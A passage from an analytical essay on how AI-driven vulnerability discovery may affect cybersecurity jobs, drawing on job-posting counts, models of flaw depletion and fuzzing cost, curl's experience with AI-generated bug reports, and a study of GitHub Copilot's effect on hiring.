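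The share of organizations that cut jobs is probably higher than 16 percent. Respondents could choose up to three effects, so an employer that had cut staff but thought three other effects more important would not be counted. Another figure may overstate job cuts. The report's text says that 32 percent of organizations reduced security analyst roles, but the chart with the same figure describes roles whose tasks are changing, which doesn't necessarily mean that jobs were lost. SANS's widely quoted finding that AI has affected the size and structure of 74 percent of teams doesn't distinguish growth from shrinkage.

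SANS also found that 68 percent of respondents said regulation had a moderate to extreme effect on their hiring, and 53 percent needed more specialists for new roles, up from 23 percent a year earlier. Some of the jobs that people credit to AI may instead exist because of new rules.

### What later data show

By October, the data on job postings were less favorable. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (2026) reports the staffing firm CyberSN's counts of US cybersecurity postings for the first nine months of each year.

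| January to September | US postings |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 |
| 2024 | 244,911 |
| 2025 | 320,210 |
| 2026 | 235,786 |

The 2026 total is 26.4 percent below that of 2025, but 2025 was unusually strong, and the 2026 total is only about 4 percent below that of 2024. CyberSN could not tell whether employers wanted fewer security workers or the market was returning to normal. The three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5 percent of one another, so there was no surge or collapse after the announcement of Mythos in April.

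CyberSN's count also conflicts with Glassdoor's. Help Net Security's *The cyber talent shortage?* (2026) notes that September was the only month to exceed its 2025 figure, and by fewer than 400 postings. Postings in CyberSN's data therefore fell in the same quarter that Glassdoor reported an 11 percent rise. A third source, Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*, is closer to Glassdoor. It reports that demand for security workers in the G7 economies grew 9.5 percent in the six months to March 2026.

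The sources also disagree about demand for AI skills. Coker (2026), in *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double*, reports on an analysis by the AI Workforce Consortium, while CyberSN found that the share of ads mentioning AI or machine learning barely changed, from 15.1 to 14.6 percent. The companies draw on different sites and sort the ads differently, so a claim about security hiring in 2026 can depend on whose count one uses.

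The mix of jobs is more revealing than the total. In CyberSN's data, postings for penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, fell by nearly half, which fits Ptacek's forecast. But research was the only one of the ten job functions to grow, by 26.1 percent, which doesn't fit the forecast unless those researchers now do different work. Postings for AI security engineers more than tripled, rising by roughly 1,750 to about 2,400. Total postings fell by more than 84,000, so the increase in the most visible new job equaled about 2 percent of the overall decline.

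Fewer job postings do not necessarily mean fewer jobs. An earlier CyberSN report, covered by SC Media, attributed a steady three-year fall in postings for security analysts to automation and outsourcing, but the official count of analysts kept growing over much of that period. Employers also advertise less when fewer people quit. In a survey by the professional association ISACA, reported by ITPro, more than half of European respondents expected no increase in their security budgets over the next year. Tight budgets could weaken hiring even if AI had no effect on the work.

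### Why an early surge cannot settle the matter

Even if the rise in hiring early in 2026 was real and caused by AI, it would be weak evidence against the view, because a sudden improvement in finding flaws can raise employment for a while and then lower it.

If a new system takes over finding flaws for the group of 50 people that handles 1,000 a year, and also turns up 3,000 old flaws that nobody knew about, the group has 4,000 flaws to deal with in the first year. People still spend 40 hours on each flaw, so the work takes 160,000 hours, or 80 people. Once the backlog is gone, 1,000 flaws a year need only 20 people. If the system then learns to write patches as well as in the earlier calculation, 6 people are enough. Someone who looked only at the first year would see employment up by 60 percent and might conclude that AI creates security jobs.

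The first year's figures are equally consistent with the opposite outcome. If attackers and new software kept the number of flaws at 4,000 a year, and people went on triaging and fixing them by hand, the group would stay at 80.

High pay also doesn't distinguish lasting demand from the temporary premium in Restrepo's model. A security executive's $8 million a year might reflect either.

A better test is whether people keep the new tasks. The main new task so far is checking AI output. In May, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 security professionals who use AI at work. Over the past year, 63 percent had spent more time reviewing or validating its output, and 65 percent had spent more time deciding when to trust it. They had reason to, since 89 percent had seen an AI recommendation lead to an incorrect outcome at their organization. Half said their organization holds human decision-makers accountable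 for such mistakes. Because an employer can't discipline a model, this accountability may keep people in the process even after machines can check the output more accurately.

The same survey is less encouraging for newcomers. Of the respondents, 56 percent said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles, although 53 percent said it was creating new ones, so some must believe both. These answers are also impressions rather than counts of hours worked. ISC2 doesn't claim to know the net effect on entry-level jobs. *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* (Poireault, 2026) describes a group that ISC2 set up in October to map the future of AI security careers.

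Employers could supply much better evidence by recording how many hours staff spend checking each machine-written patch as new models arrive. If the hours keep falling and the number of harmful patches doesn't rise, machines are taking over this new task too. If the hours stay level because each new model brings harder cases or new kinds of error, the task is staying with people.

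## Whether the supply of security flaws runs out

Whether the group in the last example ends up with 20 people or 80 depends on how many new flaws appear. People who expect security work to shrink tend to think the number of flaws is finite and good tools will eliminate them, while those who expect the work to continue think developers will add new flaws as fast as anyone removes the old ones.

A simple model shows that these two beliefs are compatible. Suppose developers introduce 1,000 flaws a year and defenders find 20 percent of the undiscovered ones each year. The number of undiscovered flaws settles at 5,000, where defenders find 1,000 a year, as many as developers introduce. Then a new tool raises the share found each year to 80 percent, while triage and fixing still take 40 hours per flaw.

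| Year | Undiscovered flaws at start | Flaws found | Staff for triage and fixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 5,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 80 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1,600 | 32 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 1,120 | 22 |
| 4 | 1,280 | 1,024 | 20 |

The tool permanently reduces the stock of flaws, which makes the software safer, but the number found each year returns to 1,000. In the long run, that number has to equal the number of new flaws each year, however good the tool is. A larger old stock therefore produces a larger surge, but the amount of work that remains afterward depends on the rate of new flaws.

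### Evidence from operating systems

Twenty years ago, researchers already disagreed about whether finding security flaws noticeably reduces the number that remain. In his 2004 workshop paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in ICAT, a US government index of published vulnerabilities. He reasoned that each release of a program contains a fixed number of flaws, so reports about it should slow as people find them.

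He fitted trend lines to reports of flaws in four operating-system releases, including Windows NT 4.0, and found no significant decline in any of them. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries over time. Pooling all 1,391 flaws, a method he knew would exaggerate depletion, suggested that half of them would be found in about 2.5 years. He concluded that the data could not rule out zero depletion.

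That does not show that the supply never shrinks. One of the four releases had only 39 recorded flaws, too few to reveal a slow decline. But Freedom to Tinker (2004), a blog on technology policy, described the analysis as showing that the supply of security bugs was practically inexhaustible. Rescorla suggested moving some effort from finding flaws to recovering from them, which would change the kind of security work people do but not necessarily reduce the amount.

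Two years later, Ozment and Schechter repeated the test with better data in *Milk or Wine*. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and searched its old source code by hand to date each flaw. Over 7.5 years, people reported 140 vulnerabilities, 87 of them in code that predated the study. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

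Ozment and Schechter estimated that people had found 67.6 percent of the original flaws by the end of the study period, which would leave about 42. The estimate comes from the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data acceptably. Depletion was also slow, since people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws. Neither study could measure how hard people were searching, so reports might have fallen because researchers lost interest in old code.

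The same data contain evidence that new flaws replenish the supply. The table below regroups the 140 vulnerabilities by when developers repaired them. Each release lasted about six months.

| Period | In original code | In newer code | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seven releases | 55 | 18 | 73 |
| Last eight releases | 32 | 35 | 67 |

Repairs to the original code fell by about half per release, but total repairs fell by only a fifth. Part of the rise in the middle column was inevitable, because the study began with almost no newer code. Still, a team fixing OpenBSD's flaws would have had nearly as much to do at the end as at the start, even though the original code was getting safer.

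Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. They found that both programs became more secure with time, but that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. One would expect this if the old flaws were running out while developers kept adding new ones.

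Some evidence also connects the number of flaws to the number of workers. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, and found that the number of people contributing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. More flaws may have brought in more people, or more people may have fixed more flaws. Either way, the finding comes from a time when people wrote the patches.

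### New code and published counts

The number of new flaws is the number of new lines of code multiplied by the flaws per line, and estimates of flaws per line vary enormously. Freedom to Tinker gave a rule of thumb of one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of typical commercial code. By the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, people had reported about one vulnerability per 152,000 lines of OpenBSD. A program of 30 million lines would have 10,000 flaws at the first rate and about 200 at the second. The first figure is an expert's guess at all the flaws in ordinary software, and the second counts only reported flaws in an unusually careful project, so neither is a safe basis for a forecast.

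Code size does not reliably predict the number of flaws either. Across eight OpenBSD releases, Ozment and Schechter found no significant correlation between the amount of code changed and the number of vulnerabilities it introduced. The release with the highest rate, 33 per million lines, added encryption software, which probably attracted more people looking for flaws.

AI can change both the amount of new code and the number of flaws per line. Suppose it quadruples the amount of new code and halves the flaws per line. The number of new flaws doubles, and the settled staff in the first table rises from 20 to 40. If AI instead cut the flaws per line by 90 percent, with the same increase in code, the number of new flaws would fall by 60 percent and 8 people would be enough. Reports that workers introduce vulnerabilities when they write code with AI, like the one in The Star, aren't enough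 to tell these cases apart. Doing so would require counting the flaws that remain in AI-written code after review and testing, and comparing them with those in human-written code from the same projects. The count should be taken after any AI checks as well, because flaws removed before release never join the stock.

Yearly counts of published vulnerabilities are hard to interpret as evidence that the supply is being replenished. ICAT added 1,307 vulnerabilities in 2002, and 39 of those published that year were in a single version of Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Rescorla considered such totals of little use for measuring depletion because they combine many programs released at different times. The totals also depend on how people search and keep records. In one peak month, 9 of the 51 new entries concerned a single program, and another peak probably resulted from an end-of-year cleanup.

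A rising count of discovered flaws can even be a sign that the supply is shrinking. In the first table, finds quadruple in the first year because defenders are rapidly depleting the existing stock, while developers still introduce 1,000 flaws a year.

### The exponential cost of fuzzing

Old flaws can also survive a search because finding them would take too much computing. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how the computing required grows, using more than four years of processor time to test almost 300 open-source programs. They found that each doubling of the number of machines produced roughly the same number of additional flaws, or fewer.

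Suppose a team has found every flaw it can in a month on 100 machines, and each doubling of the machines then reveals one more. To keep finding one new flaw a month, the team needs 200 machines the next month, 400 the month after, and 409,600 by the twelfth month. If each doubling revealed ten flaws, the team would find ten a month, but it would still have to double its machines every month.

The reason is that flaws differ greatly in how easily random inputs trigger them. If a fuzzer tries n inputs, and each has a chance p of triggering a particular flaw, then

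Chance of finding the flaw = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A flaw that one input in a million triggers has about a 1 percent chance of being found after 10,000 inputs and a more than 99.99 percent chance after 10 million. In general, a flaw that each input has probability p of triggering tends to appear after somewhere near 1/p inputs. If each flaw is half as easy to trigger as the one before, each takes about twice as many inputs to find.

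Finding known flaws again takes much less computing than finding new ones. For 25 programs with one known vulnerability each, Böhme and Falk calculated that 512 machines could find in under a minute what one machine had found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. Only the flaws that the smaller search missed require exponentially more machines. This also depends on a few flaws being easy to trigger and a great many being hard. If every flaw were equally easy to trigger, a modest increase in machines would find most of them.

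These results are projections from single runs of the fuzzers. To estimate the effect of doubling the machines, the researchers halved the recorded time of each discovery. This assumes that each machine's discoveries are immediately available to all the others, so real machines would do worse. Even under this assumption, the projected returns were poor for some programs. On Wireshark, a program that records network traffic, 64 machines were projected to cover no more code in 45 minutes than eight.

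The result supports parts of both views. It suggests that fuzzing will never find every flaw, but also that running an unchanged fuzzer on old code will create less and less work for people. Attackers who use the same fuzzer face the same costs, so doubling their machines would find only a few more flaws. Security work could therefore shrink while many flaws remain, if those flaws are too expensive for either side to find.

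### Whether AI methods escape this cost

The exponential growth in computing needed to find new flaws applies to a given fuzzer, and a better method can improve the chance of finding a flaw. Practitioners made this point when Böhme and Falk asked for reactions on Twitter. One replied that a bug's difficulty isn't fixed, since better ways of altering inputs can reduce the computing needed to find it by orders of magnitude. Böhme and Falk agreed and called for smarter fuzzers instead of more machines.

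A language model that reads code can raise the odds of finding a flaw much more. In the clinics' software, a model can notice the missing check on a file's length by reading the code, even if only one random file in a billion would trigger the flaw. But some flaws will be hard for a model to find too, perhaps because they arise only when several distant parts of a program interact. If a few flaws are easy for a model and many are hard, running it ten times as long will also bring diminishing returns, and the next large batch of discoveries will require a better model.

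Firefox is the best public example so far. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes a Mozilla post reporting that scanning the browser with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs in Firefox 148. An early version of Mythos then found 271 vulnerabilities, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) dates the announcement to April 21. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in all of April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

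The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, called security defects "finite" and said defenders could "finally find them all". Mozilla also said it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If the flaws that are hardest for AI to find are no harder than that, defenders may well be able to find every one.

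The numbers don't yet establish that the supply of security flaws runs out. The second model found twelve times as many flaws as the first, so the first search had missed most of them, and a third model might find that the second did too. The comparison is also uncontrolled, because Mozilla's team may have spent more time or computing on the second search. The numbers do show a surge like the one in year 1 of the first table. Mozilla wrote that its team had been working around the clock since February.

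Comparing independent searches gives a better estimate of how many flaws remain. If one search finds 200 flaws and another finds 100, 50 of which the first also found, then the first search found about half of all the flaws, and the total is around 400. Two similar language models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. It would be better to compare searches by a fuzzer, a model and a human expert.

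### When heavy investment favors defenders

Finding nearly all the flaws would help defenders much more than finding most of them. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) compare this to walling off a border, where half a wall achieves little because an invader can go around it, so a complete wall is far more than twice as useful. They argue that when both sides invest more in finding software flaws, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit once investment is high enough.

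An example simpler than their own model shows how this can happen. A program has ten flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with the same probability, independently of the other. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker succeeds if it finds at least one that the defender missed.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% |
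| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 9.5% |

At first, better tools help the attacker, because the defender has fixed few of the flaws the attacker finds. Once each side finds more than 50 percent of the flaws, better tools help the defender, because most of the flaws the attacker finds have already been fixed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call these two stages gap exploitation and defensive saturation.

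Fuzzers alone are unlikely to exhaust a program's security flaws, because the effort needed to find each new one grows exponentially. AI methods that improve the odds of finding flaws make exhausting them more plausible for a program like Firefox, which has an active team behind it, but each release can add new flaws. The example also assumes that users install each fix immediately, an assumption that Rescorla already regarded as a major weakness in practice.

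### A contest between attackers and defenders

How much the two sides spend depends on what they are fighting over as well as on the number of flaws. In a simple contest model, a defender and an attacker compete for a prize worth V, such as the customer records of a company. The defender makes an effort x, the attacker makes an effort y, and each unit of effort costs c. Each side wins in proportion to its effort, so the defender's expected gain is

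V × x/(x + y) − c × x

The defender increases its effort until one more unit adds as much to its expected winnings as it costs. Setting the derivative with respect to x equal to zero gives the first equation below, and doing the same for the attacker gives the second.

V × y/(x + y)² = c

V × x/(x + y)² = c

The left sides of the two equations must be equal, so x = y. Substituting this into either equation gives V/(4x) = c, so c × x = V/4. Each side spends a quarter of the prize and wins half the time.

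Suppose a new tool halves c for both sides. Since c × x = V/4 still holds, each side doubles its search effort but spends the same amount as before, and the odds don't change. In the opening section's terms, the elasticity is exactly 1.

If the tool halves the cost only for the defender, the first equation becomes

V × y/(x + y)² = c/2

The attacker's equation doesn't change. Dividing one equation by the other gives x = 2y, so the defender wins two times in three. Substituting this back gives y = 2V/(9c) and x = 4V/(9c). The defender pays c/2 per unit and the attacker pays c, so each spends 2V/9, or about 0.22V. Even with this large advantage, the defender cuts its budget by only 11 percent.

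A much larger cost advantage reduces spending more. If the defender's cost is 1/k of the attacker's, each side spends V × k/(1 + k)². With k = 10, each spends about 0.08V, a third of the original budget, and the defender wins ten times in eleven. The attacker mostly gives up, so the defender no longer needs to spend much. Spending would fall by the same amount if the attacker had the tenfold advantage, because the defender would get little for its money. The argument that attackers will keep security workers busy therefore holds only if the two sides' costs stay fairly close.

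The model assumes that only the ratio of the two efforts matters, so doubling both leaves the attacker's chances at one half. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that this assumption can be wrong. If heavy investment by both sides favors the defender, cheaper tools could reduce the attacker's chances even when both sides have them, and spending could fall as it does with a large k. Attackers can also use stolen passwords or deceive employees when software flaws become scarce, so both sides may still have reason to compete for the prize after the flaws run out.

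### The same spending with fewer workers

Employment can change even when spending stays constant, because the budget covers software and computing as well as staff. Suppose the prize is worth $40 million, so the defender spends $10 million a year, and each employee costs $200,000 a year, including overheads. If 80 percent of the budget goes to staff, the defender employs 40 people. If better tools lead it to spend only 30 percent on staff, it employs 15 people and spends the other $7 million on software and computing.

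In this example, total effort may be far higher than before, and the attacker may be just as active. To keep all 40 people at a 30 percent share, the defender would need a budget of about $26.7 million, which in the model requires the prize, V, to grow to about $107 million. V could grow that much over time as companies put more of their business online, but the growth would have to come from the value of what they are protecting, since a larger number of flaws doesn't raise V.

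The share of the budget spent on people could also rise. If machines find flaws almost for free but only people can decide what to do about them, most of it will go to those people. At an 80 percent share the defender would be back to 40 employees, and at 95 percent it would have 47.

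## What people do, and who is hired, when finding flaws is cheap

When machines can find flaws with almost no effort, people still have to triage the reports and patch the software. Triage is an example of what Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, calls evaluation, which means judging whether something is correct and fit for use. Execution means producing a first version of something, such as a program or a report. A tool that makes execution much easier can multiply the items waiting for evaluation within weeks, but training another person to evaluate them can take years.

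### How much people can check

Gan expresses the limit as a formula:

Share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human capacity ÷ human load)

Here m is the share of the checking that machines can do, however many items arrive. Human capacity is the hours that qualified people have available, and human load is the hours the rest of the checking would take. The share checked can't exceed 1.

If machines check 20 percent of items (m = 0.2) and people have time for half of the rest, 60 percent gets checked, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the number of items then doubles and no people are added, they have time for only a quarter of the rest, and the share checked falls to 40 percent. If m is 1, machines check everything, whatever the volume.

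| Human capacity as a share of load | m = 0.2 | m = 0.6 | m = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| One quarter | 40% | 70% | 93% |
| One eighth | 30% | 65% | 91% |

A team whose volume has doubled can get back to 60 percent by doubling its staff, halving the hours each item takes, or raising m from 0.2 to about 0.47. Only doubling the staff creates jobs. The team can also leave more items unchecked, and the formula can't predict which option it will choose.

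The formula treats all items alike, although they differ in importance. A team that handles the most serious reports first may remove most of the danger by checking 40 percent of them. Leaving a false report unread does no harm, but somebody usually has to read it to find out that it is false.

### False reports

The curl project, whose data-transfer software runs on billions of devices, used to pay outsiders a bounty for each vulnerability they reported. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) reports that about 15 percent of submissions had been successful over the long term, but only 5 percent were in 2025, when the number of submissions reached a record. Many of the new reports were obviously made up by language models. The project's maintainers rejected 19 reports for each successful one that year, up from five or six.

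A bounty encourages this. If the reward is $500 and a report has a 5 percent chance of earning it, the report is worth $25 on average to its sender, who therefore gains by submitting one that a language model wrote for a few cents. A maintainer may spend hours finding out that the report is wrong.

According to Happe and colleagues, curl had little success with submission forms, detection of AI-written text and checks on reporters' reputations. It stopped paying bounties on February 1, 2026. Eleven days later curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, wrote that submissions had dropped but that false AI-written reports were still arriving. He thought it was too early to know whether the drop would last.

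More staff could have cleared the false reports, but the software would have been no safer than if nobody had sent them. Jobs clearing false reports also depend on the tools staying inaccurate, since a better tool or filter removes the need for these jobs.

### True reports

The tools improved, and curl's workload grew. In *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg writes that the false reports gave way to "high quality chaos" around March 2026.

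When a larger share of reports are real, handling them can take more work, because someone still has to fix a real flaw after confirming it. Suppose a false report takes 2 hours to handle and a real one takes 40. If 5 percent of 100 reports are real, handling them all takes 390 hours. If 50 percent are real, it takes 2,100 hours.

The number of reports was also rising. In *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*, Stenberg put the rate at a little over twice that of 2025. By late May it was four to five times the 2024 rate, or more than one report a day, according to Stenberg, quoted in Willison (2026). In early June curl had 13 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, and a week later it had 18.

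In *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, Stenberg said he had apologized to curl's developers for not merging more of their proposed changes, because security reports had kept him too busy to review them. Gan's formula leaves out this effect on other work. A project can keep checking most of its security reports by neglecting everything else, so checking a high share of them doesn't prove that it has enough people.

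The maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) describes relief within days and a return to work on features and documentation. He knew of no serious incident the pause had caused, but said it was too soon to be sure. The pause may only have postponed the security work, since the first release after it contained 9 security fixes and the next, on October 14, fixed 22 vulnerabilities.

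### Flaws that hardly matter

Many reports describe real but minor problems. In June a security engineer from Trail of Bits finished a week of examining curl's code, probably with OpenAI's models. According to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, the engineer produced a list of 22 issues, and the curl project was treating one of them as a confirmed vulnerability. The others could still be worth fixing, but counting all 22 as security flaws would greatly exaggerate the danger.

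Even confirmed vulnerabilities are mostly minor. Stenberg says that over the last few years curl's team could quickly rate more than 90 percent of submissions below "high" severity. He also describes a recent type of report in which an AI model combines curl's options in a sequence that no real application is likely to use. The report is accurate because the program does misbehave, but fixing the flaw protects almost nobody.

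curl can't simply ignore these reports. Published vulnerabilities receive a CVE number, an entry in a shared catalog, and the CVE system has an appeals process. If curl refused a number to a genuine flaw, Stenberg expects that somebody else would issue one, and everyone who uses curl would then have to respond to it. He intends to refuse more often when a supposed vulnerability hurts no users.

The right response therefore depends on the type of report. Filters and removing rewards work against false reports, while serious flaws need more people or better tools to patch them. For trivial flaws, agreeing on a lower standard of care may be enough. If projects adopted such a standard, they could spend fewer hours on security even as the number of real flaws kept rising.

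### Where the extra hours come from

As with ISC2's workforce gap, a need for more work doesn't bring in more staff unless somebody pays for them. During the July pause, curl kept supporting companies with paid contracts, and Stenberg thought this might lead worried users to sign up, but none did. He concluded that commercial users weren't worried. They may also have assumed that the maintainers would deal with any real emergency for free.

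Mozilla has paid staff, and it kept up with a much larger surge. According to Happe and colleagues, it made nearly twenty times as many security fixes to Firefox in April 2026 as in an average month of 2025. New recruits can't account for most of a rise that large. The team worked around the clock, which suggests that much of the extra capacity was overtime, and that may not last.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, also had more published vulnerabilities. Its maintainers attributed the rise to better reports and acknowledged the influence of language models. Across all software, March and April 2026 had the highest counts of CVE numbers since the system began in 1999. These counts cover only flaws that somebody has already processed, so they don't measure how many reports are still waiting or how many people it took to handle the rest.

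Gan found better data on staffing at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference that publishes its submissions and reviews. Submissions that went to review rose roughly twelvefold, from 1,565 in 2019 to 19,474 in 2026. Reviews rose sixteenfold, from 4,764 to 75,859, so the number of reviews per paper increased from three to about four. From 2025 the conference required every submission to have an author registered as a reviewer, which made reviewing capacity grow with the number of submissions.

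The extra reviews may have been less thorough. Average review length fell from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026, and reviewers' average confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.77 to 3.62 on a five-point scale, mostly by 2023. Neither change proves the reviews got worse. The case shows that an institution can get far more checking done without hiring anyone, by giving the work to the people who create the need for it.

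On October 26, curl took a similar step and began requiring reporters to submit flaws of low or medium severity in public, where anyone can help assess and fix them. Stenberg expects the work per report to stay the same but hopes more people will share it. Attackers will also see these flaws slightly earlier, so curl keeps more serious ones private until it has a patch.

### How far machines can take over the checking

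Machines can already help with the first step, reproducing a flaw. A reporter can supply a reproducer, a small program that triggers the flaw. If it works, the maintainers know that something real has happened, and they can turn the program into a permanent test. Stenberg asks reporters to send a reproducer, because curl's team would otherwise have to write it, and a draft patch, even an imperfect one. If the reproducer and patch together saved 15 of the 40 hours assumed for a real report, the same team could handle 60 percent more real reports.

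The most serious flaw in curl's October release shows how well this can work. An Anthropic employee found it with the company's new scanner for open-source software and reported it on September 15, with everything needed to reproduce it. The curl team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the release forward by two weeks.

Deciding how serious the flaw was required more judgment, both about the code and about how people use it. In principle, a malicious server could use the flaw to run commands on a victim's computer. But the victim would have to be uploading about 135 kilobytes to that server, and the attacker would need to know how the victim's copy of curl arranged its memory. An attack would most likely cause a crash. The team therefore rated the flaw "high" rather than "critical".

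Checking a bug report resembles the test oracle problem. A machine can show that curl did something strange, but somebody must know whether curl was supposed to do it. Stenberg says reporters often describe behavior that the documentation already explains. A language model can read the documentation, so machines may take over part of this checking. It is harder to tell whether any real application would use a strange combination of options, because the evidence is in other people's software.

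Patches are riskier to leave to machines, since an attacker can hide a new vulnerability in an apparent repair. Happe and colleagues cite research in which automated defenses detected around 62 percent of such attacks and attacking cost about a thousandth as much as defending. At that rate, about 38 of every 100 malicious patches would get through. Gan's formula would still count them as checked, because it measures the amount of checking, not how often the checks are wrong.

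Google's patching system and the systems in DARPA's contest show that machines can do more of this work than they could a few years ago, but an organization also has to decide to use them. About 52 percent of the ICLR submissions rested on tests that a computer could in principle have rerun, and about 12 percent rested on mathematical proofs. The conference had people read both kinds, so m was close to zero for both. Gan found that the link between review scores and later citations weakened about equally in the two groups, as one would expect if neither had benefited from automatic checks.

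Better checking tools can also add to maintainers' work. Stenberg reports that whenever curl publishes vulnerabilities and their fixes, many researchers immediately use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby or gaps in the fixes. This makes the software safer but gives the maintainers more reports to read.

### Job advertisements for senior and junior staff

If more of the remaining work is evaluation, employers should prefer people who already know how to do it. Widely quoted figures from the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies that Cisco founded, seem to confirm this, with senior cybersecurity roles growing 65 percent and junior ones 5.9 percent.

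The figures count job advertisements, not people hired. Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) classifies postings in the G7 economies as senior or junior by job title, and compares those from October 2025 to March 2026 with those from the same six months a year earlier. Coker describes the 65 percent as growth between October and March, which would be far faster than the same growth over a year.

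Senior titles made up 6.7 percent of job postings and junior titles 0.7 percent. The other 92.6 percent had titles such as "security engineer", which an employer might use for a beginner or for someone with ten years' experience.

Total postings grew 9.5 percent, and the consortium's figures allow a rough estimate of growth in the majority that had no seniority label. If the published shares describe the earlier period, these unlabeled postings grew 5.5 percent, and senior titles account for about 46 percent of total growth. If the shares describe the later period, unlabeled postings grew 6.9 percent, and senior titles account for about 30 percent of total growth. In both cases, junior postings grew about as fast as unlabeled ones, so the unusual change was the increase in senior titles.

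That increase probably reflects some real preference for experience, since senior postings had also grown 46.1 percent in the preceding half-year, while junior ones fell 0.6 percent. But employers can add the word "senior" to an unchanged job, perhaps to justify higher pay. Most jobs are advertised without a seniority label, so comparing the years of experience required in those advertisements would be a better test.

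Cisco also asked 8,000 security leaders in May 2026 what was hardest to find in entry-level candidates. Experience with AI agents came first, at 49 percent, just ahead of technical depth at 48 percent. Employers who expect both may effectively be closing entry-level jobs to beginners while still advertising them.

### The Copilot experiment

Better evidence comes from software development. Raymond and Dillon (*AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, 2026) studied 5,414 multinational companies that employ 38 percent of US programmers. They measured what happened when companies adopted GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code and tests and answers questions about a program. Dillon works at Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

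Raymond and Dillon used the timing of contract reviews to study Copilot, because early adopters had been hiring more workers even before the product existed, so simply comparing companies with and without it would have been misleading. All the companies were already customers of GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code, and each had regular contract reviews on a schedule set before Copilot's launch for companies in January 2023. These reviews bring together the lawyers, security staff and buyers who must approve new software at a large company. A year after a review, companies were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than those still waiting for one.

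The review schedule was unrelated to hiring plans, so any difference in hiring that follows a review should come from Copilot. In support of this, reviews before Copilot's launch had no effect on technical hiring, and reviews after it had none on the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals.

Among companies that adopted Copilot because of a review, quarterly technical hiring was 29 percent lower after a year, at about 39 people per company instead of 55. Departures and overall technical headcount didn't change. Raymond and Dillon count people who test and secure software as technical workers, along with those who write it.

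The unchanged headcount is weak evidence that jobs are safe. Hiring 16 fewer people a quarter is only 0.2 percent of the workforce at a company with 8,000 employees, the average in the study, and is hard to detect in headcount within a year. If hiring stays lower and people keep leaving at the same rate, technical headcount must eventually fall, unless the company moves staff in from other jobs.

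Most of the reduction was among beginners. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 percent, while hiring of experienced software engineers and of infrastructure engineers held steady. People hired as experienced software engineers had about 1.3 more years of potential experience than before. Hiring for junior jobs that involve less code showed no clear decline, so youth alone does not explain the drop. Earlier experiments had found that AI assistants help novices the most with individual tasks, but a company can respond to more productive beginners by hiring fewer of them.

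Raymond and Dillon attribute at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022 to wider economic conditions rather than to Copilot. Even at companies that never adopted Copilot, monthly hiring fell from 2.7 percent of staff in January 2022 to 1.8 percent in December 2024. Raymond and Dillon also found no shift of hiring to India, which weakens the idea that AI assistants speed up offshoring.

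These results may not carry over fully to security analysts, who write less code than software engineers. The study covers large companies and a tool that mostly completed code and answered questions, and it ends in June 2025. Some of the people those companies turned away may have found technical work with smaller employers.

Gan compared workers aged 22 to 30 with those aged 35 to 64 in broader data and found no comparable effect on the young. They had not become less likely to be employed in occupations that involve more execution. But the data cover people already in the labor force and don't record hiring. If a graduate failed to get a programming job and took one in a shop, the data would still count them as employed.

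It also doesn't follow that AI has shifted demand toward evaluation in general. Gan scored 19,265 descriptions of work tasks and found that white-collar occupations involving more execution had grown more slowly in every period since 2012. This pattern began long before language models could do the work. Most of the difference in growth was between broad occupational groups, such as office support and management. The Copilot study is therefore much stronger evidence than Gan's that AI changed who got hired, though only in technical jobs at large companies.

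### Fewer beginners now, fewer checkers later

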